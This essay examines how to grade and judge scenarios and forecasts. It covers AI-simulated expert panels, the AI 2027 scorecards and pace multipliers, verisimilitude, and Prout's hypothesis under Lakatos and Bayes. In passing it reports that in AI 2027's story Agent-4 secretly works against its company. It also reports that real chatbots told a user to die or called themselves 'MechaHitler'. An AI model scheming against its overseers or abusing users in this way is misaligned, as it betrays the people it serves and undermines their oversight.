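Collecting hundreds of scores from experts is slow, so some researchers have begun to use language models instead. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts debated and agreed on 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations. They also scored how the factors influence one another and stated their confidence in each score. The discussions run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can look up the reason given for a score, which is rare in scenario work. But agreement among five characters played by one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people, because the characters all share the model's mistakes.

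Ross and Ross warn that consistency "does not guarantee full narrative coherence". One reason is that each score covers only two factors. If carbon prices speed up the building of wind farms only where the public accepts them, no single score for that effect can be right everywhere.

Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) point out another limit in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*. The scores are rankings, but the method adds them up as if they were measurements. Suppose two weak influences of +1 each oppose a moderate one of −2. The method gives a total of zero, but if the experts think of a moderate influence as three times as strong as a weak one, the total should be −1, and a different scenario might pass. Ross and colleagues therefore treat a consistent scenario as the product of one panel's judgement. They also calculate how much effort it would take to move from one consistent scenario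 to another, but their scores for Germany come from the AI panel, so the results depend on a single language model.

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, describes versions of the method that run through time as structured expert judgement, not validated dynamics. He also cites Salo and colleagues' criticism that methods of this kind may admit very few scenarios or none, and don't guarantee cautious estimates of risk. A disaster with a 5 percent chance may well count as inconsistent, and anyone who drops it for that reason will underestimate the danger. Ross responds by varying the scores at random and looking for outcomes that are rare under the panel's best guess.

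*Polyscene* formally defines what makes a sequence of events an acceptable scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely, and they treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Their program searches for every outcome that a limited number of permitted events can produce, whereas cross-impact balance produces only an end state. The program can also apply rules to the whole story. In their version of the Shell example, an oil cartel imposes an embargo and later breaks up. Each step is possible when it happens, but the story ends with the embargo still in force after the cartel has split. A rule that the cartel must stay united throughout an embargo excludes this story. Such rules partly address the old complaint that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole, but someone still has to think of them.

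The researchers tested the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs at war, including all three pairs that did go to war by the start of 2026. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three only about 2 percent of the time. But anyone who knew which countries were hostile in 2021 could have done far better than chance, and the researchers published their rules after the wars were known.

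The program lists every outcome its rules allow, so an event missing from the list is evidence against the rules. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

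## AI 2027 and its scorecards

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives most of its events a date and many of them a number. People can therefore grade it against what happens, which they can't do with a consistency score. Its authors have graded it twice and outsiders several times. The graders mostly agree about what happened, but their verdicts on the early predictions range from a few weeks late to 17 percent of the expected pace.

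### The schedule and its probability

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a meal or edit a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. By early 2026, coding agents let OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than its staff could alone, an AI R&D uplift of 1.5. In mid-2026, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into one national project. Uplift reaches about 2 by the end of the year, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March, when the model Agent-3 can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By October, its successor, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and a whistleblower has told the *New York Times* about this.

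*AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less certain after 2026. Until then, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development from 2027, and the trends steepen. The scenario takes about a year to go from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that is better than everyone at everything, but *AI 2027* says this might happen up to five times faster or slower.

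They also added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 10 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027 and less to each later year has 2027 as the mode, but still gives a 70 percent chance to AGI coming after 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) criticized *The Guardian* and others for comparing the old mode with a new median, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was. The post also listed the median forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given over the years for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

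| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2025 Lifland moved his forecast to a later date, partly because of errors in the team's timelines model. On AXRP he credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous titotal, with pointing out problems. The forecasts then shifted earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

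### One multiplier for the whole story

The team treats the scenario as a yardstick as well as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps. Write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, then make the rest of the forecast faster or slower to match. The speed is the pace multiplier, and rescaling is simple:

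new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the story) / multiplier

The takeoff in the story starts around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would start about 32 months after publication (21 / 0.65), in December 2027.

That 65 percent was the headline result in February 2026, based on data up to the end of 2025. The team could have reported a higher number from the same data, since its 15 quantitative predictions had an average multiplier of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. But seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, and the team thought this gave compute too much weight. They therefore averaged within categories first, then across them, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. They argued that most of their uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI,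 and that capabilities can be tracked directly. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the grade depend on a view about what drives AI progress.

The table applies the formula to several of these multipliers and to the top of the range from a second grading in August 2026.

| Multiplier | Source | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | February, lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
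| 0.65 | February, headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | February, mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | February, median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | August, top of the range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

So the choice of average can move the date of superintelligence by 17 months without any change in the evidence.

Using one multiplier also assumes that everything in the scenario has slowed by the same factor, but the February results show that it hasn't. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after OpenBrain's did in the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5.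 The gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Customers are therefore paying more for less capable systems than AI 2027 predicted.

One result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The research group METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The authors had published a predicted curve for the 80 percent time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds four times in five, but the curve contained an error. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve from their 2025 model and 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve, which was the public prediction. The corrected curve is a better test of the model.

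The authors don't fully accept the single multiplier either. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the rescaled takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A deeper problem with rescaling the takeoff is that in the story it comes from a feedback loop, whose strength need not follow the pace of the trends before it. If AI is a little worse at research than the authors assumed, the takeoff might take a little longer, or the loop might be too weak to produce one.

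### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, and it used about 75 percent for its forecasts. Some of the rise from 65 percent probably reflects faster progress, since revenue had grown quickly and the companies' models had improved. But the team had also changed the list of predictions it scored. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been poor, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also split uplift into separate figures for public models and for models inside the companies.

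Dropping old predictions makes sense because newer ones are more informative about the current pace. But only scoring the same list at both dates would show how much of the rise came from changes in the world rather than changes to the list.

The largest error was in predicting public salience (how much attention the public pays to AI), which had not risen in the survey the team used. One author later suggested that they should perhaps have left this category out, because public awareness doesn't speed up AI progress, and noted that leaving it out would have led to shorter timelines. The argument is sound, but the category might well have stayed on the list if salience had risen as predicted, since people are more likely to look for such arguments when a prediction has failed.

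The team found the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was closer to a miss. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI companies or started a major push for computing power. They still thought that China's best models were about six months behind, as in the story, although the gap was about four months on one index. They doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the security level OpenBrain has by then, which is supposed to stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees.

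Rescaling the timeline with a multiplier doesn't handle the missing Chinese national project well, because it treats the project as delayed when it might never happen. AI could automate AI research without the project, which matters most to the scenario's politics because it helps make China a close enough rival that OpenBrain's leaders are afraid to slow down.

Kokotajlo himself gave this measure little weight. A multiplier of 75 percent implied an automated coder in mid-2027, well before his median, but he moved his forecast only one month earlier in response.

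### Other scorecards

An independent tracker split the scenario into 53 predictions and counted how many came true, instead of measuring the speed of progress. AI agents collected the evidence, and the tracker's maintainer approved each change to a prediction's status. The results in April 2026 were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
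| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

By this count, 27 of 53 predictions, or 51 percent, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were only emerging or couldn't be tested yet raises the figure to 27 of 31, or 87 percent. Neither number is comparable with the 65 percent from February, because a prediction can be confirmed even if it came true late. If events moved at half the speed the scenario predicted, every prediction could still eventually be confirmed.

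According to the tracker, most AI capabilities were behind the scenario's schedule, but several security and government developments were ahead of it. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, roughly a year before OpenBrain's Agent-2 gets comparable hacking skills in the story.

Counting hits also rewards easy predictions. The AI Futures Project admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when *AI 2027* came out. Other claims are hard to score. *AI 2027* predicted that unprompted misbehaviour in late 2025 would not be as extreme as in 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts and partly unprompted. The AI Futures Project left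 open whether this counts against the prediction.

Graders can disagree about how to describe a miss even when the prediction is a single clear number. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from October, concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". Its main evidence was a score of 82 percent on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September, against a target of 85. It counted scores from systems that make many attempts in parallel and pick the best, so its numbers are higher than the 74.5 percent in the official grading.

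A reader replied that the scenario was only four months old in August, so a month's delay was already a large fraction of the forecast period. Another calculated that scores had risen by two points a month (12 in six months) instead of three (15 in five), which is a third slower. "A few weeks late" and "a third slower" can describe the same data, but a fixed delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a takeoff in 2027, while progress that stayed a third slower would delay its start by about ten months.

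### The dispute over 17 percent

The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65 percent figure hid the most important result. The takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the multiplier for that speedup was only 17 percent in the February grading. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied under the post.

They explained that the low number came mostly from overestimating, when they wrote *AI 2027*, how much AI tools were already speeding up research in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the beginning. Kokotajlo said the speedup had grown at roughly the rate they expected but was lower throughout.

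A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50 over some period. The authors later decide that it really started at 1.05 and has now reached 1.25. Measured from the old starting point, the multiplier is

(1.25 − 1.20) / (1.50 − 1.20) ≈ 0.17

Measured from the corrected one, it is

(1.25 − 1.05) / (1.50 − 1.20) ≈ 0.67

Lifland called the pace "17% slower" than predicted, which must be a slip, because a multiplier of 17 percent means 83 percent slower. He also stressed that nobody can observe uplift directly, so this grade compares two educated guesses.

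Kokotajlo is right that 17 percent is a misleading measure of speed. If uplift at the end of 2025 was at the level the authors had estimated for April, progress was about nine months behind the scenario. A constant delay of nine months would move the start of the takeoff from January to October 2027, while a multiplier of 0.17 would move it to 2035. But the blog was right that the error matters. A lower trend line reaches any given threshold later, and because experts misjudged AI's present effect on research, we should be less confident in their forecasts of its future effect.

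The August update shows how much the level matters. In its simplest model, uplift in coding alone, which is higher than uplift in research as a whole, follows an exponential trend. Kokotajlo guessed that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

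which gives May 2028. If the present uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the wait is 33 months and the date is May 2029. A newer METR study had found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low, because developers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey.

### Can one false story be closer to the truth than another?

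Like every rival scenario, *AI 2027* is false in some details. The scorecards depend on the assumption that some false stories are closer to the truth than others. Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness* or *verisimilitude*, and have found it surprisingly hard to define.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Karl Popper defined what makes one theory closer to the truth than another. He needed a definition because he believed that scientists replace false theories with better ones that are usually false too. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every true statement that B implies, A implies no false statement that B doesn't, and A either implies a true statement that B doesn't or avoids a false statement that B implies.

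In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, by this definition, one false theory can never be closer to the truth than another. Suppose *AI 2027* contains a false claim *f*, such as that China began nationalising its AI research in mid-2026. There are two ways it might beat a false rival.

*AI 2027* might imply a truth *t* that the rival doesn't, such as that few people used AI agents in 2025. But it also implies the falsehood *f*, so it implies "*t* and *f*", which is false. The rival doesn't imply "*t* and *f*", because then it would imply *t*. So *AI 2027* implies an extra falsehood along with the extra truth.

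Or the rival might imply a falsehood *g* that *AI 2027* doesn't, such as that AI did all programming by the end of 2025. The rival also implies "either *f* is false or *g* is true", which is true because *f* is false. *AI 2027* can't imply this statement, because it implies *f*, and the two together would imply *g*. So the rival implies a truth that *AI 2027* doesn't, as well as a falsehood.

An obvious alternative is to choose some basic features of the world and count how many each theory gets wrong. Tichý suggested this kind of approach, and Miller answered with an example about the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is cold, rainy and windy, and another says cold, dry and still. The first has made one mistake and the second three.

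Miller then introduced two new words. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new words, together with "hot", describe the same facts as the old ones.

| | Truth | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
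|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Yes | No | No |
| Rainy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windy | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Errors in hot, rainy, windy** | | **1** | **3** |
| Minnesotan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arizonan | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan** | | **3** | **1** |

The ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their forecast. For weather, it may be enough to reply that rain is a real feature and "Minnesotan" is a trick. That reply doesn't help much with scenarios, because there are often several equally natural ways to describe a trend. In the dispute over uplift, for example, one side looked at levels and the other at changes. Here is a version with invented numbers for three dates.

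| | Reality | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on the three dates | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Levels right | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Starting level and later changes right | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Forecast A has the same kind of error as *AI 2027*. It gets every level wrong but both changes right. A grader who counts levels will prefer Forecast B, but one who counts the starting level and the changes will prefer Forecast A.

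Grades for dates also depend on how the scenario is described. If every event happens two years later than a scenario predicts, the scenario has missed every date but may have got every interval between events right. This is why the tracker, the forum post and the authors could reach such different grades without disputing many facts. An overall grade makes sense only once the grader has chosen a description, and the choice should depend on what the grade is for. Someone planning for 2027 needs the dates to be right, but the interval matters much more to someone who wants to know whether automated coding leads quickly to superintelligence. Graders should also choose the description before they see the results, because otherwise they can find one that favours almost any scenario.

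### Two stories in one

Another reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories. In the first, AI improves more or less as usual until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true without the second, and the reader thought *AI 2027* treated self-improvement as a switch that solves every remaining problem.

Some sceptics had said in advance where they disagreed with the scenario. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* wrote that their technical expectations diverged from the story only at the start of 2027, when Agent-2 can more or less run AI research without people. Accurate predictions about a period on which rival views agree can't be used to tell which view is right, as with the *Limits to Growth* scenarios before 2020. Even the forecasts for 2027 overlap. When a sceptic published *My AI predictions for 2027*,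 one of the scenario's authors agreed with most of them as a description of the median case.

Second Thoughts went further, claiming that the explosive view and its more cautious rival make the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrives. Lifland replied that this would rule out any evidence for either view before then, although much of the post discussed such evidence. He expects plenty of it, but says that people will need to interpret it carefully and may not change their minds, because there may be no "obvious smoking guns". The blogger agreed to soften the claim to say that the two views don't differ *much*.

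Lifland's reply is right, but most of the published grades don't contain the evidence he has in mind, because compute, revenue and the popularity of agents could all have followed the scenario without any feedback loop. Kokotajlo does count revenue growth as fairly direct evidence of real-world capability. The blogger agreed that some $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was remarkable, but thought it was also very low for systems as able as the benchmarks suggested, which fits the view that businesses find AI hard to use.

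Uplift is more informative because it measures the loop directly. If uplift keeps doubling on schedule and companies' algorithms also improve faster than before, that would support the story's mechanism. If programmers get much faster but AI research doesn't, because experiments still need scarce chips or good judgement, that would count against it. The team knows this and now gives uplift more weight than revenue or time horizons when it forecasts the automated coder, although uplift is the quantity researchers measure least well.

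More rival forecasts would also help, because a grade for *AI 2027* alone shows how far it was from the truth but not whether anyone else was closer. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland said on AXRP that the entries had been less exciting than they had hoped. *Checking in on AI-2027* says its writer knew of nobody who had published slower predictions for the same benchmarks at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor have at least named an outcome that would count against their view. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, strong AGI within the next decade would mean that the normal-technology view had failed or was no longer useful.

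In February 2026 the authors guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Earlier scenarios and hindsight

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 looks like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted AIs that reason step by step in text, systems that answer better when given more computing time, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

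Astral Codex Ten also listed the main errors. The export limits came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted. An AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not appear. The first two events came early, so a single pace multiplier would have fitted this scenario badly as well. Alexander wrote that assessment while helping to write the sequel.

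Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and we mostly remember the ones who turned out to be right. Suppose 100 people wrote scenarios that year, and two of them had real foresight. Those two each had a 50 percent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo, and the other 98 each had a 2 percent chance of doing so by luck. On average, one scenario this good would come from the people with foresight and about two from the others. A scenario this good would therefore have about a one in three chance of reflecting foresight, which is much higher than the 2 percent chance for a scenario picked at random but too low to rely on. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them, especially on the number of forgotten scenarios, which nobody has counted.

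*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has also had scorecards. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the American government would eventually run a national AGI project. A year later, Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's forecast that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, with half the growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from more computing power and half from better algorithms. Delisle found that the evidence roughly supported the trend, with individual models up to a factor of three above or below it, which is about six months of growth.

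A broader scorecard in mid-2026 covered eight predictions. Three were on track, namely those about model abilities, the growth of effective compute and the huge sums that companies would invest. One was wrong. AGI by 2027 and the government project were still open, and it was too early to grade the intelligence explosion and superintelligence. As with *AI 2027*, the successes came mostly from extending trends.

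Of the eight predictions, the only one that failed was that open models would fall behind and secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead. The scorecard estimates that Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. This error matters because much of Aschenbrenner's policy advice, such as locking down the laboratories to keep their secrets from China, depends on that claim. The scorecard also acknowledges that the prediction was right on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay closed.

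Hindsight affects *AI 2027* less than the 2021 scenario, because *AI 2027* became famous before anyone could check it. In the invented example, a second success of the same kind would raise the probability that the author had foresight from about 34 to 93 percent, provided that people without foresight would get the prediction right only 2 percent of the time. Most of the predictions that graders could check by August 2026 were much easier than that, and the hard ones are for 2027.

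## Prout's hypothesis judged by Lakatos and by Bayes' rule

People have argued about *AI 2027* for less than two years, whereas chemists argued for about a century over a hypothesis that William Prout, an English physician, published in 1815. We know how the chemists' argument ended, so we can check how two methods would have guided them along the way. The first is Lakatos's appraisal of research programmes, and the second is Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis made the evidence more probable.

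Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and soon suggested that other atoms were made of hydrogen. His evidence was thin. He adjusted other people's measurements of gas densities, which for these gases are proportional to atomic weights. Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis*, a set of exercises for chemistry students, lists the densities before and after his adjustments. Dividing each by the density of hydrogen gives the weights in the table.

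| Gas | Weight as measured (hydrogen = 1) | Weight after Prout's adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Oxygen | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Chlorine | 34.0 | 36.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from Prout lowering the density of hydrogen by about 5 percent. Hydrogen is so light that it was hard to weigh, so some correction was reasonable. But as Le Moyne College points out, the uncertainty in chlorine's density was about half the density of hydrogen, so the data could not show whether chlorine's weight was a whole number.

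Better measurements made chlorine a serious problem for the hypothesis. One early figure for its atomic weight was 35.83, and later ones settled near 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and poor technique. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had at first believed the hypothesis, spent years measuring atomic weights more accurately than anyone before him. In 1860 he declared the hypothesis an illusion.

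Yet far more elements had weights close to whole numbers than expected by chance. The physicist Robert Strutt calculated in 1901 that the odds against such a coincidence were at least a thousand to one. Someone who scored the hypothesis one element at a time would have marked chlorine as a clear miss and could easily have overlooked this pattern.

The explanation came in the 1910s, when Frederick Soddy and others found that atoms of the same element can have different weights, called isotopes. About three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh 35 units and a quarter weigh 37, which gives the average of 35.5 that Stas had correctly measured. Prout was wrong that atoms consist of hydrogen, but nearly all their mass is in protons and neutrons. These have almost the same mass, and a proton is the nucleus of ordinary hydrogen.

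### Duhem's problem

Prout's hypothesis predicts a value for chlorine's measured atomic weight only when combined with four assumptions: that the balance is accurate, that the sample is pure, that the compound being weighed has the formula chemists think it has, and that all chlorine atoms weigh the same. The hypothesis and these assumptions can be true or false in 32 combinations. A reading of 35.5 rules out only the combination in which all five are true.

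The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo 1996) quotes his conclusion that the experiment shows at least one of the propositions used is wrong, but not which one. A physicist who blames one of them is implicitly trusting all the others. John Worrall, a philosopher who studied with Lakatos, presents this as the most direct difficulty for Karl Popper's view that scientific theories must be open to refutation by observation.

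Duhem thought that when a prediction fails, scientists choose what to blame by "good sense", which he described as motives that guide our choices without following from logic. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, note that this lets scientists respond differently to the same failure. In 1860 good sense led Stas to give up Prout's hypothesis, while other competent chemists kept it.

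### Hard core and protective belt

Imre Lakatos used Prout as one of his main examples in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He appraised a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. In his terms, the whole-number claim is the *hard core* of Prout's programme, the part its followers won't give up. The auxiliary assumptions about balances, purity and formulas form a *protective belt*. When a prediction fails, followers change something in the belt.

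Lakatos did not object to that. He called a programme *progressive* if its revisions predict new facts and researchers then find some of them, and *degenerating* if its revisions only accommodate failed predictions. Gershman (2019) mentions a famous success, the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and rejected the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They then calculated where the missing planet had to be, and observers found it there in 1846.

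Prout's programme also had a success. Its followers expected better chemistry to move measured atomic weights towards whole numbers. In 1840 Stas and his teacher Jean-Baptiste Dumas found that the atomic weight of carbon was almost exactly 12, lower than the accepted value of about 12.2.

Chlorine's measured weight did not move in the same way, and the programme's next revisions were worse. In 1843 Charles Marignac suggested that the basic unit might be half a hydrogen atom, which made 35.5 acceptable. Dumas later reduced it to a quarter. If chemists accepted any weight within 0.05 of a permitted value, 10 percent of possible weights would pass with whole units, 20 percent with half units and 40 percent with quarter units. Each revision let the hypothesis fit more results, so each fit was weaker evidence for it.

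Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, quotes Lakatos's description of an extreme kind of degeneration, in which researchers solve only problems they created themselves. The quarter unit comes close to that, since nobody needed it except to save Prout's hypothesis.

But progress doesn't prove that a hard core is true. According to Mayo, Lakatos conceded that followers could defend any hard core progressively. Someone clever enough can attach successful new ideas about the auxiliary assumptions to almost any core.

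### What makes a prediction novel

Lakatos's verdicts depend on what counts as a new fact. At first he counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory predicted it. Soddy's work on isotopes passed that test. It implied that lead from uranium ores should be lighter than ordinary lead, and in 1914 the American chemist Theodore Richards found that it was.

On this definition, though, support for a theory can depend on when a fact happened to be discovered. Astronomers had known for decades before Einstein explained it in 1915 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Few people think his explanation would have been more impressive if astronomers had been slower to notice the discrepancy. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory, and Lakatos came to accept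 this.

The two definitions give different results for chlorine. Its weight was well known before the 1910s, so it was not novel in time. But Soddy got the idea of isotopes mainly from radioactive elements that chemists could not separate, not from trying to save Prout's hypothesis. On Zahar's definition, explaining chlorine's weight therefore supported the new theory of atoms. The weight did not support Marignac's half unit, because he had introduced the half unit to fit it.

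Colin Howson and Peter Urbach deny there is any general rule against counting evidence twice. Chalmers (1999), in *What is this thing called Science?*, describes their counterexample. Someone assumes that all the counters in an urn are white, draws a counter 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and gets 495 white ones. The obvious new hypothesis is that half the counters are white. The draws both suggested this hypothesis and strongly support it.

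The urn is a special case because the person assumes that it contains some fixed share of white counters and only needs to find that share. The draws give a good estimate of the share but barely test the assumption. Similarly, refitting World3's parameters did not test its equations.

Patrick Maher offered another reason in 1988 to value predictions made in advance. Suppose one person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then predicts the hundredth. Another writes down the same 99 tosses after seeing them and makes the same prediction for the hundredth. Both have stated the same sequence, but we would trust only the first person, who evidently has some method of predicting tosses. In *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, Howson and Franklin (1991) disputed Maher's claim that how someone arrives at a hypothesis can affect how well the evidence supports it. Hudson later used a formalism from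 their paper to argue that novel predictions do have special value.

Maher's example is the closest of these to judging scenarios, because readers rarely know how a forecaster reached a conclusion. A forecast with a date on it is evidence about the forecaster's method as well as the events, so it matters that Kokotajlo published his 2021 scenario before ChatGPT existed.

### Feyerabend's time limit

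Someone who applied Lakatos's criteria in 1860 would have called Prout's programme degenerating, and would have been correct given its record. Half a century later its core turned out to be nearly right. Lakatos knew programmes could recover like this, so he didn't say scientists should abandon a programme once it starts to degenerate.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that the method never requires anyone to give up a programme. If a follower of Prout may wait ten years for the programme to recover, the same reasoning allows 20 or 60. Without a time limit the criteria have no practical force, and any limit would be arbitrary. A 50-year limit would have ended Prout's programme in 1865.

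Lakatos replied that people may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they keep an honest public record of its failures and its rival's successes, and accept that they are taking a risk. He added that editors could reasonably refuse their papers and funders could reasonably reject their applications.

This reply concedes Feyerabend's main point, since it doesn't tell an individual scientist when to stop. It also moves the problem to editors and funders, who would need a time limit of their own. But a public score is still useful to everyone outside the programme. A pharmacist in 1860 who needed the weight of chlorine should have used Stas's figure, whatever the prospects of Prout's hypothesis.

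Larry Laudan made a similar distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He proposed judging what he called research traditions by the number and importance of the problems they solve, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties they leave. He thought scientists should *accept*, and rely on, the tradition that has solved the most so far, but may *pursue* a different one if it has lately been solving problems faster. Laudan also let a tradition's central claims change over time, so he didn't need a fixed hard core.

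By Laudan's standard, a chemist in 1860 could have accepted the measured weights and still thought Prout's idea was worth working on. But his method has the same weakness as counting a scenario's correct claims, because someone has to decide what counts as one problem and how much it matters. Prout's hypothesis explained why so many weights were close to whole numbers, but not why chlorine's was 35.5. The view that the weights followed no pattern explained neither fact, but chlorine was no anomaly for it. Laudan's rule doesn't settle how many anomalies like chlorine it would take to offset Prout's success with the near-whole weights.

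### Howson and Urbach's calculation

In *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), Howson and Urbach used probabilities to work out what Prout's followers should have blamed. Their method came from a paper the philosopher Jon Dorling had published ten years earlier. They gave the hypothesis a starting probability of 90 percent, because its followers were very confident, and the accuracy of the measurements 60 percent, because chemists knew about impurities and inconsistent results. They treated the two as independent.

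They also needed the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of a reading of 35.83 in each case. If the hypothesis is true and the measurement accurate, that reading is impossible. If the hypothesis is false, they assumed the weight could be anything, which gives any particular two-decimal fraction a probability of 0.01. If the hypothesis is true but the measurement is bad, they used 0.02. That would be right if, for example, a bad measurement still fell within a quarter of a unit of the true whole number, since this leaves half as many possible readings.

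| Prout's hypothesis | Measurement | Prior | Likelihood of 35.83 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| True | Bad | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 87.8% |
| False | Accurate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 7.3% |
| False | Bad | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 4.9% |

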